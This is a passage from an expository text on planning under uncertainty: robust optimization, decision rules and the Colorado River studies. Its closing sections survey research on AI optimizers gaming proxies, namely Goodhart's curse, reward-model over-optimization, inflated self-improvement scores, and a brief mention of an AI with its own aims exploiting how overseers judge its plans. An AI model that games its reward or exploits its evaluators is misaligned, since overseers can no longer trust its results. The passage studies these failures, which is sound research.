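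In *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) instead minimize a weighted mix of the average loss on the records and the worst expected loss. The average tends to be too low for the chosen plan because of the optimizer's curse, while the worst expected loss tends to be too high. They prove that, under mild assumptions, some mix gives an unbiased estimate of the best achievable expected loss. But the right weight depends on the unknown distribution, so the analyst still has to estimate that weight.

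### The least cautious rule that is safe enough

There are so many possible ambiguity sets that the choice can seem arbitrary. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, asked which method is best without assuming that it would involve an ambiguity set at all. They considered every continuous rule that turns records into a predicted cost for each plan and then recommends the plan with the lowest prediction. A rule disappoints if the true expected cost of the recommended plan exceeds the predicted cost. (This is a yes-or-no event, whereas post-decision disappointment is an amount.)

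Predicting costs with the plain average of the records does badly by this standard, because even for a plan fixed in advance, the true cost exceeds the average about half the time, however many records there are. Van Parys and colleagues required the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rT), whatever the true distribution is, where T is the number of records and the planner chooses the rate r. They then looked for the rule with the lowest predicted costs among all those that meet this requirement.

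They proved that exactly one rule is best, and that it is a form of DRO. It predicts the worst expected cost over all distributions P whose relative entropy, with the records as P′, is at most r. The radius therefore equals the required rate.

The proof relies on Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is P, the theorem puts the probability of getting records that look like P′ at roughly e^(−T × relative entropy). If the relative entropy is below r, P produces such records too often for a safe rule to underestimate the cost when they occur, so the rule has to predict at least the true cost under P. This applies to every P within the radius, so a safe rule can't predict less than the highest of their costs, which is exactly what the DRO rule predicts.

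For example, if a machine has not failed in T days of records and r = 0.05, the DRO rule uses a failure rate of 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9 percent a day. If that were the true rate, the probability of T days without a failure would be e^(−0.05T), which is 0.7 percent for 100 days. A less cautious rule might use 4 percent after the same record. If the true rate were 4.5 percent, that estimate would be too low, and the probability of a clean record would be about e^(−0.046T), which falls more slowly than the required e^(−0.05T).

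The example also shows why it matters that the records come first in the relative entropy. Most earlier work put them second, which prevents the adversary from giving any probability to an outcome missing from the records. If the records contained no failures, the assumed failure rate would then be zero. Van Parys and colleagues' version lets the adversary give probability to unseen outcomes, but the planner has to list all the possible outcomes in advance.

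To provide this safety, the rule adds about √(2r) standard deviations to the average cost for small r, or 0.32 with r = 0.05. With 1,000 records, that is ten times the standard error. The theorem describes what happens as the number of records grows. For a fixed number of records T, the corresponding bound is (T + 1)^d × e^(−rT), where d is the number of possible outcomes. With five outcomes and r = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 for 500 records, which makes it useless. It is 11 percent for 700 records and two in ten million for 1,000.

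The original theorem requires independent records and a finite list of outcomes. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2021) extends it to some kinds of records in which each observation depends on earlier ones, such as those from Markov chains. The best rule is still a form of DRO, but the shape of the ambiguity set depends on how the data arise. The planner must know that the true distribution belongs to a family described by certain parameters, and be able to summarize the records in a statistic that obeys a law similar to Sanov's.

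### Whether the plans are any better

The theorem identifies the lowest predicted cost that is safe enough, but a plan with a reliable predicted cost may still cost more than another plan. Lam compares DRO with choosing the plan that would have done best on the records, and judges both by the optimality gap, which is how much worse a plan is than the truly best one. He proves that in large samples, DRO with a shrinking ball can't improve on the simpler method.

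The argument is easiest to follow with a single decision. Let x* be the best plan. Random error in the records shifts the simple plan to x* + e, and DRO adds a deliberate shift b. Near a smooth optimum, the gap is proportional to the square of the distance from x*, so the gap for the DRO plan is proportional to

(e + b)² = e² + b² + 2eb.

The first term is the gap for the simple plan. The second is always positive. The third averages zero, because e is as likely to be positive as negative, but it makes the gap more variable. So DRO makes the gap larger on average and less predictable, unless b is negligible. In the earlier example, a shop lost d² dollars for missing demand by d items, and weekly demand had a standard deviation of 20. With 100 weeks of records, the simple plan costs an average of 4 dollars a week more than the best plan. If the shop adds one item for safety, the average gap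 rises to 5 dollars.

Lam's theorem applies only when the loss is smooth, the number of decisions is small compared with the number of records, and the records come from the distribution that the plan will face. He lists situations in which other methods can do better, such as small samples, problems with very many decisions, and sets of related problems that can share data. He also allows that caution can slightly improve the average gap, but the improvement becomes negligible in large samples.

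Gotoh and colleagues also find that DRO does little for the average result, but they consider the average the wrong test. They show that a small amount of caution δ worsens the average result roughly in proportion to δ² and reduces the variance of the result in proportion to δ. The same pattern appears in Scarf's shop if demand is normal. Ordering 103 items instead of 108 lowers expected profit by 0.3 percent and the variance of profit by 16 percent. Ordering 98 lowers the variance by 31 percent, about twice as much, but expected profit by 1.4 percent, about four times as much.

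The effect was estimated on real data with the bootstrap. In a model that classifies breast tumours, fitted to 569 cases, a little caution improved the average score by 1.1 percent and cut its variance by 33 percent. For the portfolio of ten assets, every level of caution lowered the average score, but one level cut the variance by 42 percent while lowering the average by only 0.07 percent.

The two papers disagree about whether lower variance is worth having. Lam argues that planners who dislike variable results should include that preference in the objective, and that the variation averages out over many repetitions. Gotoh and colleagues value low variance because it makes the expected result less sensitive to errors in the distribution, as the chi-squared formula shows. Lam's argument is stronger for a shop that faces the same demand distribution every day for years, but Gotoh and colleagues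 have the stronger argument when the records may not represent the future, a possibility that Lam's theorem excludes by assumption.

Another objection is that DRO protects against absurd distributions. Tsang and Shehadeh note that for many ambiguity sets the worst-case distribution has only a few possible values, like the two demands in Scarf's problem, even when the true distribution is continuous. Actual results are then often better than the guarantee. An overseer can check by asking to see the worst-case distribution. If it is absurd, the guarantee is still valid, but the planner may be giving up profit to guard against something that won't happen.

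### When the world really changes

DRO seems best suited to situations where the future differs from the records, but the evidence from such situations is mixed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares standard models with methods designed to withstand such changes, using 15 prediction tasks in which the test data differ realistically from the training data. Some of the robust methods had a smaller gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data, but they were less accurate on familiar data. A smaller gap is not a benefit in itself. If accuracy falls from 90 to 84 percent on familiar data and stays at 80 percent on changed data, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4 without any improvement on changed data. Across models, accuracy on changed data rose in line with accuracy on familiar data, so improving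 the ordinary model may help as much as using a robust method.

One kind of change is a shift in the mix of groups in a population. A natural ambiguity set then contains every possible mix of the groups. The worst mix consists entirely of the group for which the model does worst, so DRO minimizes that group's loss. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested five standard models on five benchmarks. Their mean accuracy was 72 to 74 percent, but their accuracy in the worst group was only 45 to 48 percent. TabICL, a newer model pre-trained on other tables, had the highest worst-group accuracy, but it beat XGBoost, an older method, by only 1.5 percentage points. Better general-purpose models have therefore not removed the need for protection against shifts in the mix of groups.

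The planner has to anticipate the type of change as well as its size. A radius chosen from the number of records allows only for sampling error. With 100 days of normal demand, the records in Scarf's shop are on average about 4 items away from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. If demand then rises by 30 items a day, the new distribution is far outside a ball of that size. Increasing the radius to 30 would make the guarantee safe, but the shop would still order the same amount, because the penalty is the same for every order size. A plan that suits higher demand would need a different set, such as one in which each day's demand may rise by up to 30 items.

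## How can plans be compared when the probabilities or the model are in doubt?

A planner who uses DRO still has to decide which distributions belong in the ambiguity set, and sometimes experts can't agree on that either. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs the big dams on the Colorado River, expects the river to become drier but reports no scientific consensus on how likely any particular flow is. There are several rules for choosing a plan in this situation, known as deep uncertainty, and they often lead to different choices.

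### Three plans and three winners

The table shows what three plans would yield in three scenarios whose estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Regret is again the value of the best plan minus the value of the chosen one, here calculated separately for each scenario.

| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
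| A | 100 | 60 | −50 | 77 | −50 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 30 | 73 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |

Plan A has the highest expected value. Plan C has the best worst result, so maximin picks C. Plan B has the smallest maximum regret, so a rule called minimax regret picks B. A's largest regret is 95 because in the third scenario it loses 50 while C would have earned 45.

A's lead in expected value is small. If 0.05 of probability moves from the first scenario to the third, A falls to 69.5 and B to 70.5, so B becomes the best plan. Moving 0.04 is enough to tie them, and few people can estimate the chance of an unusual event to within four percentage points.

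### Maximin and minimax regret

Abraham Wald developed maximin as a decision rule in the 1940s. It needs no probabilities, and the plan it selects, C, is guaranteed to yield 45 whichever scenario occurs. The rule makes sense if an opponent will see the plan and then choose the scenario, or if a bad result would be fatal.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except each plan's worst result. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines being allowed to open one of several envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202, and another contains anywhere from $2 to $500 million. The maximin choice is the first, because it guarantees at least $201. In the table, maximin would rank C above B even if C yielded only 31 in every scenario.

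Leonard Savage's minimax regret, from 1951, counts only the losses that a better choice would have avoided. Suppose we add a fourth scenario in which all three plans lose 60. Maximin now ranks the plans equally, because they all have the same worst result. Minimax regret still picks B, because none of the plans avoids the new loss.

But minimax regret can change its choice when someone adds a plan that nobody wants. Suppose plan D yields 180 in the first scenario and loses 200 in the other two. All three rules reject it, because its expected value is only 66, its worst result is a loss of 200, and its largest regret is 270. But adding D raises B's regret in the first scenario from 20 to 100, while A's largest regret stays at 95, so minimax regret now picks A instead of B. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the decision of an overseer who uses this rule.

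### Using a set of probabilities

Maximin uses no information about probabilities, but people often have some. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule that picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility across all the probability distributions that seem possible. DRO applies this rule to optimization.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described the kind of choice this theory explains. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this preference, because red and black can't both have less than a 50 percent chance. But if the chance of red could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, a bet on either colour might have only a 40 percent chance of winning.

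Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule. Under the most distinctive axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn has exactly a 50 percent chance of winning.

If up to 0.05 of probability may move from the first scenario to the third, the lowest expected values are 69.5 for A, 70.5 for B and 45 for C, so the rule picks B. If up to 0.6 may move, B's lowest value is 43 and the rule picks C. The rule is the same as maximizing expected value when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution.

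The theory gives no method for choosing the set of distributions, although the answer depends on its most extreme member. The rule can also lead people to abandon their plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "black or yellow" has two chances in three, while "red or yellow" might have only one in three, so a person following the rule picks the first. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. Black might now have no chance, whereas red has at least one in three, so after updating every distribution in the set, the person wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. An overseer using this rule could approve a plan while knowing that the next piece of news will either give a reason to drop it or leave no reason to prefer it.

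### Penalizing departures from a trusted model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start with a planner who has one trusted model but suspects that it is somewhat wrong. Instead of drawing a sharp boundary around the acceptable distributions, they charge for distance from the trusted one. A plan's score is the lowest value, over all distributions, of

expected value + θ × relative entropy,

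where the relative entropy measures how far the distribution is from the trusted model and θ is the price of moving away from it. As in the DRO version that charges an adversary for divergence, the answer has a formula:

score = −θ × log(average of exp(−value/θ)),

where the average uses the trusted probabilities. A high θ expresses confidence in the model.

| θ | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
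| 500 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 45 | A |
| 50 | 42.6 | 70.2 | 45 | B |
| 5 | −38.5 | 41.5 | 45 | C |

Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by checking whether the available data could distinguish the resulting worst distribution from the trusted model. With θ = 50, the worst distribution for A gives the third scenario a probability of 64 percent instead of 10 percent. Twenty past cases would almost certainly reveal a difference that large, so an overseer with that much relevant data should use a higher θ.

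One objection to this method is that an expected-utility maximizer who trusts the model and strongly dislikes risk would rank plans in exactly the same way, so choices alone can't show whether someone distrusts the model or just fears losses. Another is that the method can't protect against a disaster that the trusted model leaves out completely, a limit it shares with ambiguity sets that only reweight past records.

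### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would treat doubt about a model as another probability. Suppose a second model gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and we think it has a 20 percent chance of being right. Weighting the two models by their chances of being right gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.2 and 0.16. The expected values are then 68 for A and 70 for B, so B is better even without a pessimistic decision rule. B has the higher expected value whenever the second model has more than about a 13 percent chance of being right.

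Fear of a large loss doesn't require a special rule either. If losing 50 would bankrupt the company, the overseer can count it as a larger loss. B becomes the better plan once that loss counts as more than 90.

The Bayesian can also point out that C has the highest expected value only if the third scenario has a probability of at least 62.5 percent. If an overseer thinks that scenario is unlikely and has already allowed for how bad the loss would be, choosing C gives up a lot of expected value to avoid that loss.

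This reply is strong when people can list the plausible models and roughly agree on their chances. It is weaker when the true model may not be on the list, or when the weights are as arbitrary as some of the priors in the dispute over charity estimates. Even then, the 13 percent figure is useful because people who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 13 percent.

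### Asking how wrong the inputs can be

Info-gap analysis, developed by Ben-Haim, turns this kind of break-even calculation into a general procedure. The analyst starts with the best available estimate and considers a range of possible values around it, which widens as a number h increases. The overseer sets the lowest acceptable result as a target. For each plan, the analyst finds the largest h at which the plan still meets the target for every value in the range. That h is the plan's robustness, and the overseer picks the most robust plan.

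In the simplest case,

robustness = (estimated value − target) / error scale,

where the error scale is how fast the plan's worst value falls as h increases. In the three-plan example, h can be the amount of probability that moves from the first scenario to the third. The error scale is then 150 for A, 50 for B and zero for C, which never changes.

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.013 | misses | misses |
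| 72 | 0.033 | 0.02 | misses |
| 60 | 0.113 | 0.26 | misses |
| 40 | 0.247 | 0.66 | no limit |

A is the most robust plan for targets above 71, B for targets between 45 and 71, and C for targets of 45 or less. Ben-Haim stresses that rankings can reverse as the target changes, and that a plan has no robustness if the target equals its estimated value. An overseer who insists on the 77 estimated for A is relying on every input being right.

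The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse requires probabilities that the analyst may not have, so Ben-Haim offers info-gap as an alternative. He also shows that the most robust plan is sometimes the one most likely to meet the target, even though nobody knows that probability. This happens, for instance, if each plan's outcome is normally distributed around its estimate, with a standard deviation proportional to the plan's error scale.

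Sniedovich raises two objections. The first is that info-gap is a form of maximin, not the radically new theory that Ben-Haim's books describe. In the equivalent maximin game, the planner chooses a plan and a value of h, and nature then chooses the worst inputs within the range set by h. The planner scores h if the plan still meets the target and zero if it doesn't. The maximin solution to this game is the info-gap solution. Ben-Haim had argued that info-gap can't be maximin because its ranges can widen forever and so contain no worst case, but the game needs a worst case only for each h. Sniedovich's proof shows that info-gap isn't radically new, though it could still be useful.

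The second, more serious objection is that info-gap examines only the area around the estimate, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, info-gap puts 60 percent in the first asset, and the investor meets the target as long as the true pair of returns lies within 7.2 of the estimated pair. If the estimates are 20 and 10, it puts everything in the first asset, and if they are 10 and 20, everything in the second. These allocations are the same whether the true returns could be 8 away from the estimates or 8,000.

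The same thing can happen with the three plans. With a target of 72, info-gap ranks A above B because A can withstand a slightly larger error. But if the third scenario's true probability is 0.3 higher than assumed, A's expected value is 32 and B's is 58.

Info-gap is therefore most useful when the overseer has some idea of how large the errors usually are. If past probability estimates were typically wrong by 0.1, a robustness of 0.033 is far too low and 0.26 is ample. When no such record exists, Sniedovich recommends repeating the analysis from very different starting estimates.

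### Searching for the scenarios where a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, tests plans against a much wider range of inputs. The people affected by a decision first agree on their goals, the available actions, the uncertainties and a computer model that connects them. Analysts then run a plan through hundreds or thousands of scenarios and record whether it meets the goals in each. An algorithm searches the results for a simple description of the failures, such as "demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and the new pipeline is late". A good description covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The planners revise the plan to address that weakness and test it again.

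This reverses the usual order of work. The participants don't have to agree on probabilities before they start, and they need to discuss only the scenarios that would change their decision.

One of the largest applications is the Colorado River Basin Study, which the Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began in 2010. The river supplies nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. The analysts combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures running to 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

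Under existing management, the states on the lower river were vulnerable if both the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the average flow over eight years fell below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The study then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, water reuse and conservation. In each simulated future, a package added its next measure only when reservoir levels and recent flows dropped below set thresholds.

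In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. No package worked in every future. Follow-up work published in 2015 estimated that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 percent or higher, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes such as water markets or new technologies. The analysis therefore needed a probability only at the end, when the states could debate whether a severe decline was that likely.

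The Bureau of Reclamation still uses this approach. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes 400 simulated sequences of river flow for testing new operating rules. Half of the sequences come from recent history, climate models and a scenario of continued drying. An algorithm chose the other half from two larger collections, each time adding the sequence that differed most from those already selected. The sequences' average flows range from about 8 million to 20 million acre-feet a year.

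The algorithm chose the 400 sequences for variety, so a plan that fails in 100 of them does not have a 25 percent chance of failing. People who count failures may still treat all scenarios as equally likely, and the count depends on who chose the scenarios. The Bureau of Reclamation, for example, removed 996 very wet sequences from one collection before sampling it, so that doubtful high flows wouldn't make the whole set wetter. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgement about probability. With equal weights, plan B has the highest average in the three-plan table. An analyst could give C the highest average just by splitting the third scenario into five versions with the same results and again weighting every scenario equally.

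### Plans that can be revised or undone

All these rules assume that the choice is final. Suppose instead that the overseer can start with plan A, will learn in time if the third scenario is coming, and can then switch to C at a loss of 15. Plan A now yields 100, 60 and 30, and its expected value rises from 77 to 85. Its largest regret falls from 95 to 15, so A is now also the best plan under minimax regret, and maximin is the only rule under which C is still best.

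The exit also makes the probabilities matter much less. Without the exit, A loses its lead when 0.04 of probability moves from the first scenario to the third, but with it A keeps its lead until 0.57 has moved. The exit is worth 8 to the overseer if the original probabilities are right. If 0.05 has moved, it is worth 11, because the best plan without it is B at 70.5 and A with the exit is worth 81.5.

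The exit is worth this much only if the warning is reliable. Suppose the warning system misses the third scenario half the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time in the other two. An overseer who switches at every alarm can expect only 75.5, less than from A without any exit. Most alarms would be false, so it would be better to ignore them. A plan that can be undone in theory also offers little protection if nobody has the authority, money or time to undo it.

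An adjustable plan sets its responses in advance, like the shop's rule for reordering stock. A revisable plan also lets people respond to events nobody anticipated. Planners can keep this freedom by starting with the measures that several plans share and postponing those that are expensive or permanent. One of the four Colorado packages contained only measures that two of the others shared. After the study, the states began to develop the measures they were least likely to regret.

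In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework for operating the Colorado River's two main reservoirs, but it adopted detailed guidelines only for 2027 and 2028. According to BizTucson's *Tucson’s Water Supply Remains Resilient*, officials will generally write new guidelines every two years. This lets them respond to new information about the river's flow. The guidelines were also kept short-term because the seven states had failed to agree on long-term ones after four years of talks, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026).

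Frequent revision also makes planning harder for people who must make long-term commitments. A farmer who plants an orchard needs water for decades, and a city that builds a desalination plant needs to know whether it will still want the water in 2040. If the rules may change every two years, both have to plan for more possibilities. The freedom to revise is most valuable when useful information will arrive soon and a mistake would be hard to repair, and least valuable when other people need to rely on the plan.

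## What changes when an AI system searches for the plan?

A planning team might compare ten plans, while an AI system can compare a million. If all the plans are equally good, the larger search raises the expected disappointment only from 1.54 standard deviations to 4.86. The greater danger is that a million plans will include some very unusual ones, whose estimates are much less reliable. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are truly worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about nine times in ten.

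The other difference is that the same model may propose the plans and supply the estimates that rank them. Suppose the workshop asks a language model to plan its week, and the model estimates that a unit of x takes 1.6 machine hours when it really takes 2. The model will propose making about 33 units of x and 47 of y, and estimate that this earns 1,933. The plan really needs 113 machine hours. Asking the same model to check the plan would repeat the error, which both inflated the estimate and led the model to propose so much x.

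### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a long search inflates the reported result. They gave language models a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. In each of 20 rounds, the model saw the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The same model followed each version on a small set of test items, which stayed the same in every round, as in most such systems. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out items.

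The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, depending on the model and the task, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On the banking task, the score on 16 items rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was crude. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instruction. Selecting rewrites by score does more harm when most of them lower accuracy. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. About one time in six, the rewrite will score higher than the current instruction. When it does, it will appear to gain 2.6 points on average, 7.6 more than its true effect.

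None of the stricter tests that Hu and Tang tried beat the simple rule over whole runs. With 16 items, choosing a version on half the items and confirming it on the other half gave held-out accuracy 1.6 points lower on average than the simple rule. A threshold based on Bayesian shrinkage did 2.1 points worse, though either difference could be due to chance. On a question-sorting task, a conventional significance test did 7 points worse with one model and 12 points worse with another, because it rejected real improvements. The simple rule may do well because it becomes stricter automatically. Once an instruction has had a lucky score, every later version has to beat that score on the same items.

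A small audit at the end of the search helped more. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items that the search had never used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as a search with 16 items. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so 64 items are enough to detect a wildly inflated result but too few to confirm a small improvement. Shrinking each accepted gain, using only the search's own records, also removed most of the average bias, but it left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings. All the candidates shared part of the error, so comparing them with each other could not reveal it.

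The effect also appeared in GEPA, another program that evolves instructions. When GEPA started from its best earlier result, its measured gains were 25 points on each of two tasks with 16 test items, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang's largest model had only 27 billion parameters, and their tasks had clear right answers, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models or longer projects.

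### Goodhart's curse

With enough test items, Hu and Tang's score would have equalled the accuracy they wanted. Often, though, the score is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made line count a worse measure of their useful work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

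Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. A powerful search for plans with high proxy scores tends to find those whose scores most overstate how well they meet the goal. The system needs no ill will to pick these plans, because they score highest. The problem gets worse as the search becomes more powerful, since a wider search can find smaller loopholes.

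Arbital argues that the usual corrections are vulnerable to the same problem. Shrinkage relies on a prior and on estimates of how large the errors are, and a wide enough search will find plans for which these are wrong. An AI system could instead treat its goal as uncertain and avoid plans that might be bad. But that protects people only where the system is uncertain, and the protection ends if the system becomes confident in a mistaken definition of the goal. A system cautious enough to avoid every such mistake might never act.

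Still, an imperfect proxy can be very useful. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that if the goal and the proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. The harm therefore depends on how the proxy goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

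| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus random error, so high scores include lucky errors | The highest estimate among ten equal product lines |
| Extremal | The proxy follows the goal in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes | A drug helps more at higher doses, until the largest dose does nothing |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal | A teacher changes the grades on tests |
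| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Any inexact proxy produces regressional error, which shrinkage corrects. The other three need different remedies. A wider search makes extremal error more likely, because it reaches plans unlike any in the records. Causal error becomes a risk when an AI system can influence the measurements that determine its score. The adversarial case would include an AI system that had its own aims and knew how the overseer would judge its plans.

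### Over-optimized reward models

Researchers have measured Goodhart's curse in the training of language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train a language model to earn high predicted rewards. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when this training goes too far. They replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so they could measure the true reward at every stage. The gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the relative entropy between the new model and the original one. Beyond some point it stalled or fell, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

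The square root also appears in a simpler form of optimization, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The relative entropy is then about log N − 1, and the highest of N normally distributed values grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log N.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that how much search is safe depends on how much data the reward model learned from. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers. If the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the others, even a perfect learner can at best pick the best of those 2M. The gain is therefore limited by √(log M) as well as by the square root of the relative entropy. At that rate, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. Real reward models do generalize from one answer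 to another, but the rule still explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward in experiments with up to 8,192 answers per question. It implies that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Searching longer without more data leads to over-optimization.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the same rise and fall in story writing. The gold judge was a language model trained to predict readers' votes on Reddit stories. Smaller judges learned to imitate it, and each then trained a writing model by choosing one story from each pair the model wrote. In one run, the gold judge's rating of the writing model peaked at 803, then fell to about 500 as training continued.

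Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples therefore doesn't show how reliable its scores will be under optimization. Among writers trained with a reasoning judge, the largest peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

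The gold judge is also only a proxy. In one setting, when the gold judge's rating of a writer was at its highest, 94 percent of that writer's stories had the same opening line. The gold judge also came from the same family of models as the smaller judges and, like some of them, answered without reasoning, so it may share their errors. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

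The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimization occurs even when developers train on preferences without a separate reward model, and even when they only select among finished answers.

### Rare errors that defeat a penalty

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimization by subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty proportional to the trained model's relative entropy from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

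Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t³ under the original model. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new model could produce them once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 1,000,000/100,000 = 10. The extreme outputs have become 10¹³ times as likely, but they are so rare that the relative entropy is only about

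0.00001 × (log 10¹³ − 1) = 0.0003.

If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a relative entropy of at least 10²/2 = 50. With heavy tails, the new model gets a much higher score for almost no penalty, but it is no more useful to people, because its behaviour is unchanged in 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs. Even larger and rarer errors would make the penalty smaller still.

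If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, the outcome is much better. Weakening the penalty under these conditions raises the true value without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the rewards for typical text were approximately normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring string they found in 1 percent of outputs would have required a relative entropy of 13 and raised the reward by about 0.02.

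Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and his colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all of the very highest proxy scores come from this mediocre group, so a stricter selection drives the average true value towards 1 and never far beyond it. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but outputs near 1 need the least luck to reach a high score.)

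*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats such dependent errors more generally by dropping the assumption of independence. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain that the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. They argue that for general-purpose AI, the default is plausibly the harmful case, in which more optimization makes things worse. Since nobody can tell in advance where optimization starts to do harm, they call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems. That warning is sound, but their claim about the default is a judgement about errors that nobody has measured.

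A different penalty can close the loophole. Relative entropy averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, so a rare output adds little to the penalty even when its ratio is extreme. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. In the example above, this gives 18 instead of 0.0003. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rényi penalties limit the inflation of the score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios, and at infinite order the penalty depends only on the largest one.

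Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses, which can matter more than all other gains and losses combined.

### Pessimistic planning

As a system searches longer for a plan, the true reward often rises and then falls. A limited search can therefore be better than a longer one or none, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this pattern, called Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable optimizer of a proxy brings about a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal, while a sufficiently constrained optimizer can improve on the present situation.

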